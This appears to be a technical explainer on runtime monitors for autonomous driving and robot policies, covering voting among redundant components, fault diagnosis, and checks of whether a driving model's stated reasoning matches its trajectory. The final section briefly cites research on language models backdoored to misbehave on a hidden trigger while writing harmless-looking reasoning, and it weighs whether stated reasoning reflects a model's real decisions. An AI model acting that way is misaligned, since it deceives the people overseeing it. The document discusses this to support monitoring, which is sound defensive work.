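A monitor with a set tolerance can report that two components disagree, but a single comparison does not show which is wrong. Engineers can often find the faulty component by combining several comparisons. This method usually assumes that components fail independently, but experiments with separately written programs contradict that assumption.

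### Equal answers and compatible answers

Two estimates of a car's speed describe the same quantity, so they should be equal apart from noise. Their comparison function is the absolute difference, |v₁ − v₂|. A cyclist's detected position and predicted path are different kinds of output, so they need only be compatible. Their comparison function is the earlier check on stored predictions, the distance between the detected position and the one predicted for that moment:

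d = |p_detected(t) − p_predicted(t)|

Suppose a path computed half a second ago places the cyclist's current position 19.2 metres ahead and 1.1 metres to the right, and the detector finds her 20.0 metres ahead and 1.0 metre to the right. The distance between the two positions is √(0.8² + 0.1²), or about 0.8 metres. If the predictor outputs several paths, the monitor can use the nearest one. It should ignore very improbable paths, because otherwise a predictor that spread twenty paths across the road would pass almost any test.

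Subtraction can also make two outputs comparable. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) describes a car that gets its position from GPS and its movement from cameras. If two successive GPS positions are 2.0 metres apart and the cameras measure 1.4 metres of movement in the same direction, the two sources differ by 0.6 metres.

Comparing lists of objects takes more steps. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) describes a monitor that keeps only the objects that both sensors should be able to see and that lie within 5 metres of a drivable lane. One test fails if the two lists contain different numbers of objects. The monitor then pairs up the closest objects across the two lists. A second test fails if the positions in any pair differ by 2.5 metres or more, and a third fails if their classes differ. When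 the lists come from different moments, the monitor uses each object's estimated speed to adjust its position before comparing them.

These tests can detect a fault but misidentify its type. If one detector misses a pedestrian but reports a ghost (an object that does not exist) elsewhere, the object counts still match. The monitor may then pair the ghost with the pedestrian and report a position error. Conversely, *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) notes that a large position error can look like a missed object and a ghost together.

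### Three speed estimates

Suppose three components estimate a car's speed as 10.0, 10.1 and 12.0 metres a second, and the tolerance is 0.5.

| Estimates compared | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.1 | Pass |
| First and third | 2.0 | Fail |
| Second and third | 1.9 | Fail |

Both failed tests involve the third estimate. An error in the first alone would not explain why the second and third disagree, so if only one estimate is wrong, it must be the third. With only two estimates, 10.0 and 12.0, the monitor would detect the fault but could not locate it.

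The results would be the same if the first two estimates shared an error and the third was correct. *A Unified Framework for Runtime Verification and Model-Based Diagnosis in LOLA* (2026) uses a method that finds both explanations. The method starts with conflicts, which are sets of components that cannot all be healthy given what the monitor observed. Here the conflicts are {1, 3} and {2, 3}. A diagnosis must contain at least one member of every conflict, and it is minimal if no component can be removed from it. The minimal diagnoses are {3} and {1, 2}.

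The number of diagnoses can grow quickly. In the paper's example, an alarm system with four components has two conflicts and three minimal diagnoses. Observations with other inputs may rule out some of these diagnoses.

A monitor that chooses {3} because it is smaller assumes that single faults are more common than shared ones. Suppose each estimate is wrong 1% of the time, independently. The third alone is then wrong about 0.98% of the time, while the first two are wrong together only 0.01% of the time, and their errors would also have to be similar. The odds are about 100 to 1 in favour of {3}. But if the first two share a weakness that gives both the same wrong value 0.2% of the time, the odds fall to about 5 to 1, and the monitor blames the healthy component in about one case in six.

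### Diagnostic graphs

A diagnostic graph shows which tests can reveal which faults. It comes from 1967 work by Preparata, Metze and Chien on processors that test each other. In their model, a test run by a healthy processor always gives the correct result, while a test run by a faulty one may give any result.

A graph is t-diagnosable if the test results always identify every faulty processor when at most t are faulty. This requires at least 2t + 1 processors, each tested by at least t others. The tests must also connect different groups of processors well enough. If three processors all test each other, the results can therefore locate one fault.

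Antonante and colleagues illustrate the limit with five processors in a ring, each testing the next. Suppose the fifth reports a fault in the first, and all other tests pass. The first processor may be the only faulty one, but the second may be faulty too, because only the first tests it. The ring can locate one fault but not two, although five processors could locate two with more tests.

deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose voting among AI models and require 3f + 1 models to tolerate f faulty ones, which means four models for one fault. The larger number is necessary when the models must reach agreement by exchanging messages, because a faulty model may send different answers to different recipients. A single monitor that reads one answer from each model needs only 2f + 1 for a correct majority, but the monitor itself can then fail.

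The 2022 version of the diagnostic graph lists the possible faults of each component and each output. It separates the two because a monitor can test an output directly but usually must infer that the component behind it has failed. The number of faults the graph can identify depends on how reliable its tests are. The table gives this number for the graph that Antonante and colleagues built for a driving system. All three types of test pass when nothing is wrong.

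| Type of test | Some of the faults it covers are present | All of them are present | Simultaneous faults always identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | Fails | Fails | 5 |
| Weak-OR | Fails | May pass or fail | 3 |
| Weaker-OR | May pass or fail | May pass or fail | 0 |

Two classifiers trained on similar data may give the same wrong label, so a comparison between them is at best Weak-OR. With Weaker-OR tests, every test may pass despite a single fault, so the guarantee no longer holds. The researchers used the Weaker-OR model for their deterministic method because these tests are the easiest to build.

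### The 2022 evaluation

Antonante and colleagues tested their monitors on Apollo 7, Baidu's open-source driving software, in the LGSVL simulator. They monitored a camera detector, a lidar detector, a radar detector and the program that combines their results. The graph contained 16 possible faults, one for each of the four components and three (detection, position and class) for each of the four outputs. Eighteen tests compared the outputs in pairs. The monitor ran these tests every 0.3 seconds as the car drove through difficult scenes, such as one with an overturned truck and one with a pedestrian hidden behind a parked vehicle. This produced 1,650 sets of test results: 1,320 for training, 165 for validation and 165 for the final evaluation.

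The researchers compared three ways of identifying the faults:

- The deterministic method searches for the smallest set of faults that explains the failed tests.
- The probabilistic method uses a factor graph, a network of linked probabilities, to find the most likely set of faults. It learns from the training data how reliable each test is.
- The learned method trains a graph neural network to predict the faults from the pattern of test results.

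They also tried two simple rules. One marks every output involved in a failed test as faulty. The other marks only the least trusted of those outputs, using a fixed order that ranks the radar highest and the camera lowest. The table shows each method's accuracy in percent. For the learned method, it shows the accuracy of the network that did best on single sets of results.

| Method | Identifying faults, one set of results | Identifying faults, two consecutive sets | Detecting whether any fault exists, one set |
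|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | 93.3 | 93.6 | 76.7 |
| Learned (GraphSAGE) | 92.8 | 92.7 | 76.7 |
| Blame the least trusted | 92.4 | 90.2 | 89.1 |
| Deterministic | 91.1 | 89.3 | 89.1 |
| Blame every output involved | 84.8 | 83.9 | 89.1 |

The differences among the top methods are small. With 165 test sets and 16 possible faults, each method made 2,640 judgements, and the probabilistic method got only 24 more right than the fixed order of trust. Results taken 0.3 seconds apart are also not independent.

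As in the ETL tests, a method can have high accuracy and still miss many faults. The probabilistic method found only 67% of the faults, and 85% of the faults it reported were real.

The probabilistic method was also worse than the simple rules at detecting whether anything was wrong, because it may explain a failed test as a false alarm. Engineers can raise the alarm whenever a test fails and use the probabilistic method only to find the cause. The method took less than 4 milliseconds per run.

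The formula behind the probabilistic method underestimates how often a test passes when outputs share an error. Suppose a test detects each fault with probability 0.9 and raises a false alarm for each healthy output with probability 0.01. If one of two outputs is faulty, the formula gives the test a 9.9% chance of passing (0.1 × 0.99). If both are faulty, it gives a 1% chance (0.1 × 0.1). But when two detectors miss the same object for the same reason, the test is more likely to pass than when only one misses it.

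A separate simulation with a deer crossing the road shows the effect. The radar detected the deer and the camera did not, so the monitor raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car was travelling at 8.43 metres a second and needed about 1.4 seconds to stop. As the car approached, the deer left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's. The camera and lidar both missed it, so no test failed and the alarm stopped until the radar detected the deer again. The researchers suggest a test that accounts for an object's recent presence, since a deer that leaves one sensor's view is probably still there.

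In ten runs of this scene under different light and weather, the monitor raised no false alarms and warned an average of 7.5 seconds before the collision. The simulated car did not act on the warnings. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) adds an estimate of how much danger an identified fault creates for the car's planned path, but leaves to future work a complete monitor that influences the driving.

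### The arithmetic of majority votes

If a controller has three models for the same task, it can use the answer that at least two of them give. Suppose each model is wrong on 1% of inputs, independently of the others. Two or three of them are wrong together with probability

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about 0.03%. Voting thus makes errors about 34 times rarer.

Now suppose all three models also fail together on 0.2% of inputs. Several components failing on the same input for the same reason is called a common-cause failure. The majority is then wrong on about 0.23% of inputs. Adding two more models of the same kind would cut the independent part of that from about 0.03% to about 0.001% but leave the 0.2% unchanged. Identical copies are the extreme case. A second copy of the predictor in the Waymo cars that hit the same pickup truck would presumably have made the same wrong prediction.

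Agreement is evidence of correctness only if wrong answers are unlikely to match. Two position estimates with unrelated errors will seldom agree within the tolerance. But unrelated errors from two four-class detectors will often match by chance, because only three wrong labels are possible for each input.

The best voting rule also depends on which errors matter most. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) describes three rules for combining detectors. The affirmative rule accepts an object that any detector reports, the consensus rule requires at least half of them to report it, and the unanimous rule requires all of them. The table applies these rules to three detectors that independently miss 1% of objects and report a ghost at a given empty spot 1% of the time. The third column adds shared misses on 0.2% of objects.

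| Rule | Objects missed | Objects missed with shared failures | Ghosts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 0.0001% | 0.2% | 3.0% |
| Consensus | 0.03% | 0.23% | 0.03% |
| Unanimous | 3.0% | 3.2% | 0.0001% |

deVadoss and Artzt give the example of five driving modules, four of which take an object on the road for a plastic bag while the fifth takes it for a person. The majority outvotes the fifth and the car drives on. They present this as a success because the object really is a bag, but the car does not know that. If hitting a person is 1,000 times as bad as stopping without need, the car should stop whenever the chance of a person exceeds about 0.1%. One dissenting module may well be enough to justify that, depending on how often it is wrong.

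### Knight and Leveson's experiment

N-version programming applies voting to ordinary software. Several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority's answer. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) recounts the experiment. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities, working without communicating, each wrote a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran the programs on a million random inputs and found that they failed together significantly more often than independent programs would. Later work traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in geometry.

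Programs written independently can still fail together, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose no program fails on 98% of inputs, and each program fails on a random half of the remaining 2%. Each program is then wrong on 1% of all inputs. Two programs fail together on a quarter of the hard inputs, or 0.5% of all inputs, instead of the 0.01% expected if failures were independent. On a hard input, at least two of three programs are wrong with probability one-half, so a majority vote is wrong on 1% of all inputs, the same rate as a single program.

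Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, using the original specification. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, each of which wrote one program. Forty-eight programs passed the 200 acceptance tests and then ran on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed on the same input in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

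Most of the shared failures came from one mistake. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three points. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A program with this mistake would wrongly report that the points do not fit inside a circle of radius 6. The mistake appeared in programs by different agents and in all three languages, so using a different agent or language did not reliably prevent it.

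Voting still helped. Single programs failed on 387 inputs on average, while the 17,296 possible groups of three failed on 131. However, one program failed on 10,469 inputs, more than half of all the failures. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173, so much of the gain came from outvoting it. Voting could not remove the circle mistake when two of the three programs shared it. The worst group failed on 419 inputs, which is also the number on which at least two programs failed together within each language.

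### Measuring diversity among trained models

These programs shared a specification, and trained models may similarly share training data, labelling mistakes and gaps in what the data covers. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) studied how the errors of image-recognition networks are related and concluded that engineers cannot assume that these errors are independent, even when the networks use different data sources. The paper presents these results as preliminary and not directly applicable to sensors as different as cameras, lidar and radar.

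Nagao and Machida offer two measures of how much a group of detectors can gain from voting. Coverage is the share of objects that at least one detector gets right, and certainty is the share that all of them get right. Suppose a scene contains a person, a bicycle and a dog. Two detectors both find the person, only one finds the bicycle, and neither finds the dog. Coverage is 2/3 and certainty is 1/3. (The full definitions also count ghosts as errors and average the shares over all images.)

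According to Nagao and Machida, the reliability of any voting rule lies between certainty and coverage. If two detectors always make the same errors, the two measures are equal and voting does not improve reliability. A wide gap means that one detector is often right when the other is wrong, but a voting rule reaches the upper limit, coverage, only if it picks the right detector every time.

Both measures require recordings with known correct answers, because a monitor on the road cannot count the objects that every detector misses. Engineers can run all the models on the same labelled inputs and count how often they fail together, as in the Knight and Leveson experiment. If three models never fail together on n independent inputs, engineers can be 95% confident that the true rate of shared failures is below about 3/n. To show that it is below 0.03%, the rate of wrong majorities in the independent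 example, they would need about 10,000 independent inputs without a shared failure.

Using different types of sensors can remove some common causes of failure. Direct sunlight may blind a camera while a radar continues to measure distances correctly. But *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a study of faults in outward-looking sensors, warns that this protection can fail when the fault lies in shared software or in the calibration. Software may freeze or delay the data before the controller combines it. A calibration error can shift one sensor's measurements relative to another's while each sensor still appears to work normally.

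Different training data can help with objects that one data set lacks if the other contains them. Different methods can help because they fail in different conditions. In the localisation system described by Antonante and colleagues, for instance, GPS becomes unreliable near tall buildings, while measuring movement from camera images may fail in crowded scenes. A crowded street with tall buildings could still make both fail at once, so engineers should look for such combinations when choosing test recordings.

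### A physical check among the voters

A simple check based on physics has no training data, so gaps in that data cannot affect it. Suppose a tenth of a second ago, all three speed estimates from the earlier example were 11.9 metres per second, and the first two are now 10.0 and 10.1. The car would have to decelerate at 18 or 19 metres per second squared to slow down that quickly, but tyres on a dry road allow only about 10. The third estimate, now 12.0, requires an acceleration of just 1 metre per second squared. The check therefore rejects the first two estimates, even though they are the majority.

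In a diagnostic graph, this check tests a single output. The failed checks add the conflicts {1} and {2} to the earlier {1, 3} and {2, 3}, which leaves {1, 2} as the only minimal diagnosis. The check can also locate a fault with only two estimates, if one of them has changed impossibly fast. Antonante and colleagues include a similar test, which compares a lidar program's estimate of the car's movement with what the car could physically do.

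If the earlier reading and the limit were correct, an estimate that fails the check is impossible. Engineers should therefore let the check reject estimates, because a simple majority could outvote it if it had only one vote among several. Passing the check is much weaker evidence, since a speed can be physically possible and still wrong.

Taking readings closer together also increases the error in the acceleration. If the speed has an error of 0.1 metres a second, the error in the acceleration is 1 metre per second squared for readings a tenth of a second apart and 10 for readings a hundredth of a second apart. The larger error would make the check reject healthy estimates.

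*Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* acknowledges that a monitor simpler than the system it watches can find only some of that system's errors. It concentrates on errors that could lead to unsafe driving, such as wrong positions and speeds, and adds that no single limit separates safe from unsafe errors in every situation. If two speed estimates drifted away from the truth together by half a metre per second every second, the acceleration check would miss it, because the car could really be slowing down at that rate. To detect the drift, engineers would need another source of speed with different weaknesses, such as GPS.

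## Comparing a policy's actions with its earlier plans and stated reasons

When a robot executes only the first part of an action chunk before its policy runs again, the new chunk overlaps the rest of the old one. A monitor can compare the overlapping parts without a second component or an extra sensor. Some driving models also output a written description of the manoeuvre they are about to make, which a monitor can compare with the trajectory.

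### Measuring the overlap between two chunks

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, measure the difference between two successive chunks with a temporal consistency error (TCE). Let H be the number of actions in a chunk, s the number that the robot executes before the next inference, and D the number of values in each action. The two chunks share H − s moments, and

TCE = Σ |a_old − a_new|² / ((H − s) × D)

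Here a_old and a_new are the actions that the two chunks assign to the same moment, and the sum covers all the shared moments.

Suppose a robot slides a gripper across a table, and each action is a forward speed and a sideways speed in metres per second, so D = 2. With H = 4 and s = 2, the chunks share two moments.

| Shared moment | Old chunk | New chunk | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (0.10, 0.00) | (0.10, 0.10) | 0.01 |
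| Second | (0.20, 0.00) | (0.20, 0.30) | 0.09 |

The squared differences add up to 0.10, and dividing by 2 × 2 gives a TCE of 0.025. If the new chunk had kept the sideways speeds at zero, the TCE would be zero. Some policies output only one action per inference, so their chunks never overlap. For these, Huang and colleagues use the difference between successive actions instead.

A high TCE has several possible causes. The new image may justify a new plan, the old chunk may be based on stale data, or the policy may be switching back and forth between plans. ActProbe therefore combines the TCE with the size of the current chunk (the square root of the sum of its squared values), because unusually large movements often come before a failure. At every inference, a small neural network with about 24,000 parameters takes both numbers and the elapsed time as input and outputs the probability that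 the run will fail. Huang and colleagues trained it on recorded successful and failed runs.

### Left or right of an obstacle

Many robot policies are generative, meaning they draw each plan at random from a learned distribution. If the people who demonstrated a task passed an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, the policy may plan to go left at one inference and right at the next. Both plans are good, and switching between them does no harm while the robot is still far from the obstacle. But a monitor that compares the two plans will measure a large difference and may raise a false alarm.

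Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, avoid this by comparing sets of plans. Their method, STAC (statistical measures of temporal action consistency), is also the action-chunk monitor in Agia's dissertation. At each inference, STAC draws 32 or 256 plans from the policy, depending on the task, and measures how much this set differs from the one drawn at the previous inference, over only the time steps that both sets cover.

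One of the distances they tested is the maximum mean discrepancy. It defines the similarity of two plans as exp(−d²/β), where d is the distance between them and β sets the scale. The discrepancy is the average similarity within the old set, plus the average within the new set, minus twice the average between the sets. For example, if left-hand and right-hand plans are 1 metre apart and β is 1 square metre, two plans on the same side have a similarity of 1, and two on opposite sides have a similarity of exp(−1), or 0.37.

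| Old set | New set | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Half left, half right | Half left, half right | 0 |
| Half left, half right | All right | 0.32 |
| All left | All right | 1.26 |

In the first row, the average similarity is 0.68 both within each set and between the two sets, so the discrepancy is 0.68 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.68 = 0. Comparing a single plan from each set would have found them passing on opposite sides half the time. The third row is the dangerous case, in which a policy that had settled on the left now plans only to pass on the right.

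In the second row, the discrepancy rises even though nothing is wrong, because the policy has to choose a side as the robot approaches the obstacle. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* criticises STAC for treating such moments as uncertain.

In the box-closing task, Agia and colleagues also tested a check that used the minimum distance between plans instead of comparing whole distributions, as STAC does. With the changed boxes, both checks detected nearly all failures, but the minimum-distance check raised an alarm in 73% of the successful runs and STAC in 7%.

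### Adding up the disagreement over a run

STAC adds up the discrepancies since the start of the run and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold calibrated on successful runs. The total can reveal a policy that jitters slightly all the time, even if no single discrepancy stands out. Unlike CUSUM, STAC does not subtract the normal level at each step, so its total grows even in a healthy run.

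This makes the total depend on how long the run lasts. If each comparison adds 0.1, a successful run that finishes after 20 comparisons reaches 2.0. A failed run that continues to a time limit of 40 comparisons reaches 4.0, even though its plans disagreed no more than the successful run's. With a threshold of 2.5, the monitor would detect the failure on the 26th comparison, after a successful run would have finished.

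*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* compared totals over whole runs with sums over a recent window. Whole-run totals could be more accurate, but they raised alarms much later and did best on tasks where failed runs lasted much longer than successful ones. The researchers concluded that using these totals identifies failures mainly by their length. That may be good enough for sorting recordings, but a late alarm does little to help a robot avoid an imminent failure.

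### When successive plans agree and are wrong

STAC misses many failures in which a robot stalls in front of a box or repeatedly plans to put an object in the wrong place. The robot's successive plans agree in these cases, so STAC's total stays low.

Agia and colleagues added a second check for these cases. Twice in each run, a vision-language model (a model that accepts both images and text) receives a video of the run so far, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit. It answers a series of questions about the robot's progress and then classifies the run as "ok" or "failure". The model needs the times because a half-closed box is normal early in a run but a sign of failure near the end. When GPT-4o, the model used in most of these tests, received only the latest image instead of the video, it classified every run in the box task as a failure.

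GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to respond. Agia and colleagues accept this delay because a stalled robot seldom needs immediate action, and they use STAC to detect sudden, erratic movements. In the changed box task, STAC raised alarms after 14.7 seconds on average and GPT-4o after 21.0 seconds.

The combined monitor, Sentinel, raises an alarm when either check does. In simulated tests where most failures were consistent ones, STAC alone detected 44% of failures and Sentinel 93%, with a 7% increase in false alarms. The researchers also tested a real robot that had to push a chair under a table, using 10 failed and 10 successful runs.

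| Monitor | Failures detected (of 10) | False alarms (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| STAC | 8 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 0 |
| Sentinel | 10 | 1 |

With so few runs, one different outcome would change a rate by ten percentage points. GPT-4o is also from 2024, so neither its delay nor its accuracy is a good guide to current models.

### FIPER: how scattered the plans are

FIPER, the monitor introduced in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, doesn't compare a plan with an earlier one. It draws a set of plans at one moment and measures how scattered they are. For each future step, it divides space into cells and calculates the share p of the plans that falls in each cell. It then computes the entropy

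E = −Σ p log₂ p

and adds the values for all the steps in the chunk.

If four of eight plans pass to the left and fall in one cell, and the other four pass to the right and fall in another, the entropy is 1 bit. If each plan falls in its own cell, the entropy is 3 bits. A choice between two good routes therefore scores much lower than a wide scatter. When the policy settles on one side, the entropy falls to zero, but STAC's discrepancy rises.

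FIPER's second signal detects unfamiliar images. Two neural networks receive the policy's internal representation of its camera images. The first has fixed random weights, and the researchers train the second to reproduce the first one's output on successful runs. Their outputs nearly match on familiar images but usually differ on unfamiliar ones. FIPER sums each signal over a recent window and raises an alarm only when both sums exceed their thresholds. Neither an unusual object that doesn't disturb the policy nor a moment of scattered plans in a familiar scene is enough to trigger the alarm.

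The researchers tested FIPER on five tasks: sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing a T-shaped object in simulation, and folding a rope and pushing a chair with real robots. They compared it with STAC and three methods that detect unfamiliar images or actions. FIPER's balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs that triggered no alarm, was 0.78, compared with 0.69 for the next best method and 0.68 for STAC. FIPER raised its alarms after 30% of the maximum run length on average, and STAC after 42%.

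FIPER detected 91% of failures but also raised a false alarm in 35% of successful runs, although the researchers had set their thresholds for false-alarm rates between 1% and 10%. This version's threshold varies over the run and treats each moment separately, so it carries no guarantee for a whole run. Many of the test runs also involved changed objects or positions. With a threshold that does carry a guarantee under familiar conditions, FIPER detected 72% of failures and raised false alarms in 16% of successful runs. The researchers chose each method's window and threshold type by its results on these same tasks, so all the reported scores are probably somewhat optimistic.

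### ActProbe's results and the limits of comparison

Huang and colleagues tested ActProbe with four policies in two simulators of household and tabletop tasks. Their main measure is the AUC for telling failing runs from successful ones after the first quarter of each run. ActProbe averaged 0.76, compared with 0.71 for the strongest overall baseline, SAFE-MLP, which reads the policy's internal values. On tasks absent from the training data, ActProbe averaged 0.74 and SAFE-MLP averaged 0.65. SAFE-MLP's score may have dropped more because the internal values mix the appearance of a scene with the policy's behaviour.

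| | STAC | FIPER | ActProbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans drawn per inference | 32 or 256 | A set | 1 |
| Recorded runs it needs | Successful | Successful | Successful and failed |
| A main result | 99% of failures detected, 6% false alarms (closing a box) | 91% of failures detected, 35% false alarms (five tasks) | AUC of 0.76 after a quarter of the run |
| Reported computing cost | "Negligible" | "Little" | About 3 milliseconds per call |

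This table doesn't support a ranking of the monitors, because the policies and tasks differ, AUC doesn't measure how many false alarms a particular threshold causes, and only ActProbe was trained on examples of failure. The monitors' computational overhead is also hard to compare. STAC and FIPER sample their plans in parallel on a graphics processor, so their overhead depends on the policy and on how much spare computing capacity the robot has. ActProbe uses only the plan that the policy already outputs.

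Results for STAC also differ between papers. On recorded runs with the T-shaped object, Agia and colleagues report a balanced accuracy above 0.90. FIPER reports 0.71 on the same recordings, but it averages over ten thresholds and chooses the settings differently. Huang and colleagues compare ActProbe with "STAC-Single", which draws only one plan per inference and so leaves out STAC's main idea.

They have some evidence against that idea. For one policy, they trained similar small networks on either the overlap between two single plans or the spread among repeated samples, both measured by squared error. On new tasks, the overlap gave an AUC of 0.71 and the repeated samples 0.68. Perhaps that policy seldom faced a choice like left or right, or perhaps a network trained on failures learns to discount harmless switches. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

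ActProbe's results on a real robot were weak. Huang and colleagues ran a policy on a humanoid that had to pick up a pear or a milk carton, then applied three monitors to the recordings. A monitor was correct if it raised an alarm in a failed trial or none in a successful one. ActProbe was correct in 11 of 24 trials, SAFE-MLP in 5 and STAC-Single in 1. Random guessing would be correct in about 12, yet Huang and colleagues present the result as evidence that ActProbe transfers from simulation to a real robot. All the thresholds came from simulated runs of a different robot, and a monitor that is wrong in 23 of 24 trials probably has a badly set threshold. The trials are therefore stronger evidence that the monitors need recalibrating than that any one signal is best.

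### When a written statement can serve as a rule

Comparing chunks can show that a policy has changed its plan, but not whether either plan matches the intended manoeuvre. For that, the monitor needs a separate record of the intention, such as the statement that Alpamayo 1.5 writes before each trajectory. Yu and colleagues treat the statement as a rule that the trajectory should satisfy. This makes sense only if the statement is itself sound, so two of the researchers judged the 150 statements without looking at the trajectories. They accepted a statement if it passed three tests:

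- The camera images support every fact it cites.
- The manoeuvre it proposes is safe.
- The facts are a plausible reason for the manoeuvre.

Of the 50 rejected statements, 43 cited something the images did not support, 7 proposed an unsafe manoeuvre and 6 were illogical. These counts overlap because 6 statements failed two tests. One of the rejected statements was to keep a distance from the vehicle ahead, but that vehicle was in the next lane.

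The statements were least reliable for manoeuvres that require the model to work out the lane layout or judge whether a gap is free. The researchers accepted only 16 of 42 statements about changing lanes and 3 of 8 about yielding, compared with 61 of 75 about keeping to a lane and 40 of 52 about following another vehicle. One person assigned most of these labels. A second annotator independently judged only 10 of the pairs and agreed on 9.

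### Three monitors for statements and trajectories

Yu and colleagues then built three monitors to find the 26 trajectories that did not match their reliable statements. The first uses fixed rules to look up phrases from the statement in a dictionary of 200 entries, derive labels such as "turn left" from the trajectory's speed, acceleration and curvature, and check that the labels match in order. Its F1 score was only 0.38. One difficulty is that people, and models trained on their language, can describe a lane change in many ways.

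The second monitor gives the statement to a judge, usually a large language model, along with the car's planned position, speed and acceleration at intervals of 0.8 seconds. The judge rates how well the two match from 1 to 5, and the monitor raises an alarm at 1 or 2. With four different judges, the F1 scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.62.

Many of its false alarms came from bends in the road. In one case, the stated manoeuvre was to nudge left because a trash bin stuck out into the lane. The car moved 1.5 metres left relative to the lane, from 0.96 metres right of its centre to 0.54 metres left of it. But because the lane curved to the right, the trajectory ended 6.58 metres to the right of the line along which the car was initially pointing, which looks like the opposite manoeuvre.

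The third monitor gives the judge this lane-relative evidence as well. It takes the possible routes from a detailed map, chooses the one closest to the trajectory, and calculates the car's distance from the centre of that lane at each point. F1 rose for every judge, to between 0.65 and 0.82. The last column of the table gives the median time per verdict with lane evidence.

| Judge | F1, positions only | F1, with lane evidence | False alarms on 74 matching pairs | Seconds per verdict |
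|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.58 | 0.71 | 28 → 16 | 30.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.62 | 0.78 | 16 → 7 | 3.75 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 15 → 4 | Not measured |
| Jev 1.14 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 28 → 22 | 0.10 |

The evidence given to a judge can matter more than which model does the judging. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, did better with lane evidence than the much more capable Claude Opus 5.5 did without it.

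The remaining errors had other causes. One judge rejected a "stop" because the almost stationary car was creeping forward at a few centimetres a second. Judges also lacked the positions of other vehicles, so they had to guess from the car's own speed whether it was keeping its distance. Adding the missing measurements would fix such errors more easily than using a larger model.

Speed is another obstacle because Alpamayo produces ten plans a second. Jev, which outputs probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text, nearly kept up, but it was the least accurate judge with lane evidence. DeepSeek could check about one plan in 38. Checking every plan may be unnecessary, because successive plans overlap for several seconds. Yu and colleagues also tried raising an alarm only after two consecutive mismatches. With Qwen3.5-4B as the judge, this raised the share of alarms that were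 correct from 58% to 88% but lowered the share of mismatches detected from 88% to 60%.

### Mismatches and unsafe trajectories

Seven of the 26 mismatched trajectories were unsafe (27%), compared with 2 of the 74 that matched (3%). If matching were unrelated to safety and the pairs were independent, a difference at least this large in the same direction would arise by chance in about one in a thousand such samples. The percentages are less certain, since they would change to 24% and 4% if the annotator had judged one of the seven unsafe mismatches to be a match.

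Most mismatches are still harmless, so even a perfect consistency monitor would flag 19 safe trajectories and 7 unsafe ones. With lane evidence, all four judges flagged those 7 unsafe trajectories, but they also flagged between 18 and 38 of the 91 safe ones. Yu and colleagues compared the judges with two simple monitors that don't use the statement. One detects unusual camera images, and the other raises an alarm when a road user is within the area the car could reach in two seconds. Neither flagged more than 4 of the 9 unsafe trajectories, but stronger safety monitors might have found more.

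The researchers also collected 15 unsafe trajectories from hazardous or unusual scenes, all with reliable statements. Ten of the trajectories did not match their statements. Depending on the judge, the monitor with lane evidence flagged 7 to 10 of the 15 and the one without it flagged 7 to 9, so lane evidence had no clear advantage on these trajectories. In all these tests, the monitors were run on recorded pairs, and their alarms did not affect the driving.

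### Does the stated reasoning drive the action?

A model's statement may not describe how the model chose its trajectory. The same network could write a plausible commentary that has no influence on the car's movements. The monitor would then not be checking the trajectory against the model's actual reasons for choosing it.

A researcher can test whether a model's stated reasoning affects its actions by changing the statement and measuring whether the trajectory changes too. Yu and colleagues report that in such tests on VLADriveBench, a 2026 benchmark for driving models, Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning influenced its actions but ORION's did not. Engineers therefore need to test the particular model they intend to monitor.

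The other evidence is less direct. Priyadershi and Frtunikj disturbed the sensor inputs of an earlier model, Alpamayo-R1, and found that its trajectories deviated 5.3 times more when the stated reasoning also changed. They therefore recommend monitoring the reasoning. But they changed the images rather than the reasoning itself, and a severe disturbance could affect the stated reasoning and the trajectory separately. Foutter and colleagues found that further training by trial and error often improved the trajectories of Alpamayo models while the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. Driving evidently could improve without better stated reasoning, though this doesn't show that the stated reasoning had no influence.

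A consistency check remains useful even if the objection is correct. If the statement is to stop at a red light but the trajectory continues through the junction, the two outputs conflict, whichever the network computed first. If the statement is also reliable, the car is about to depart from a manoeuvre that suits the scene. The difference between 27% and 3% is also a relation between outputs, so engineers can use it as a warning sign without knowing its cause, provided they measure it again for each model. Yu and colleagues cite work by Severi and colleagues on language models deliberately trained to misbehave on a hidden signal while writing harmless-looking reasoning. Severi and colleagues suggest comparing the reasoning with the final response, because the harmful behaviour appears only in the response.

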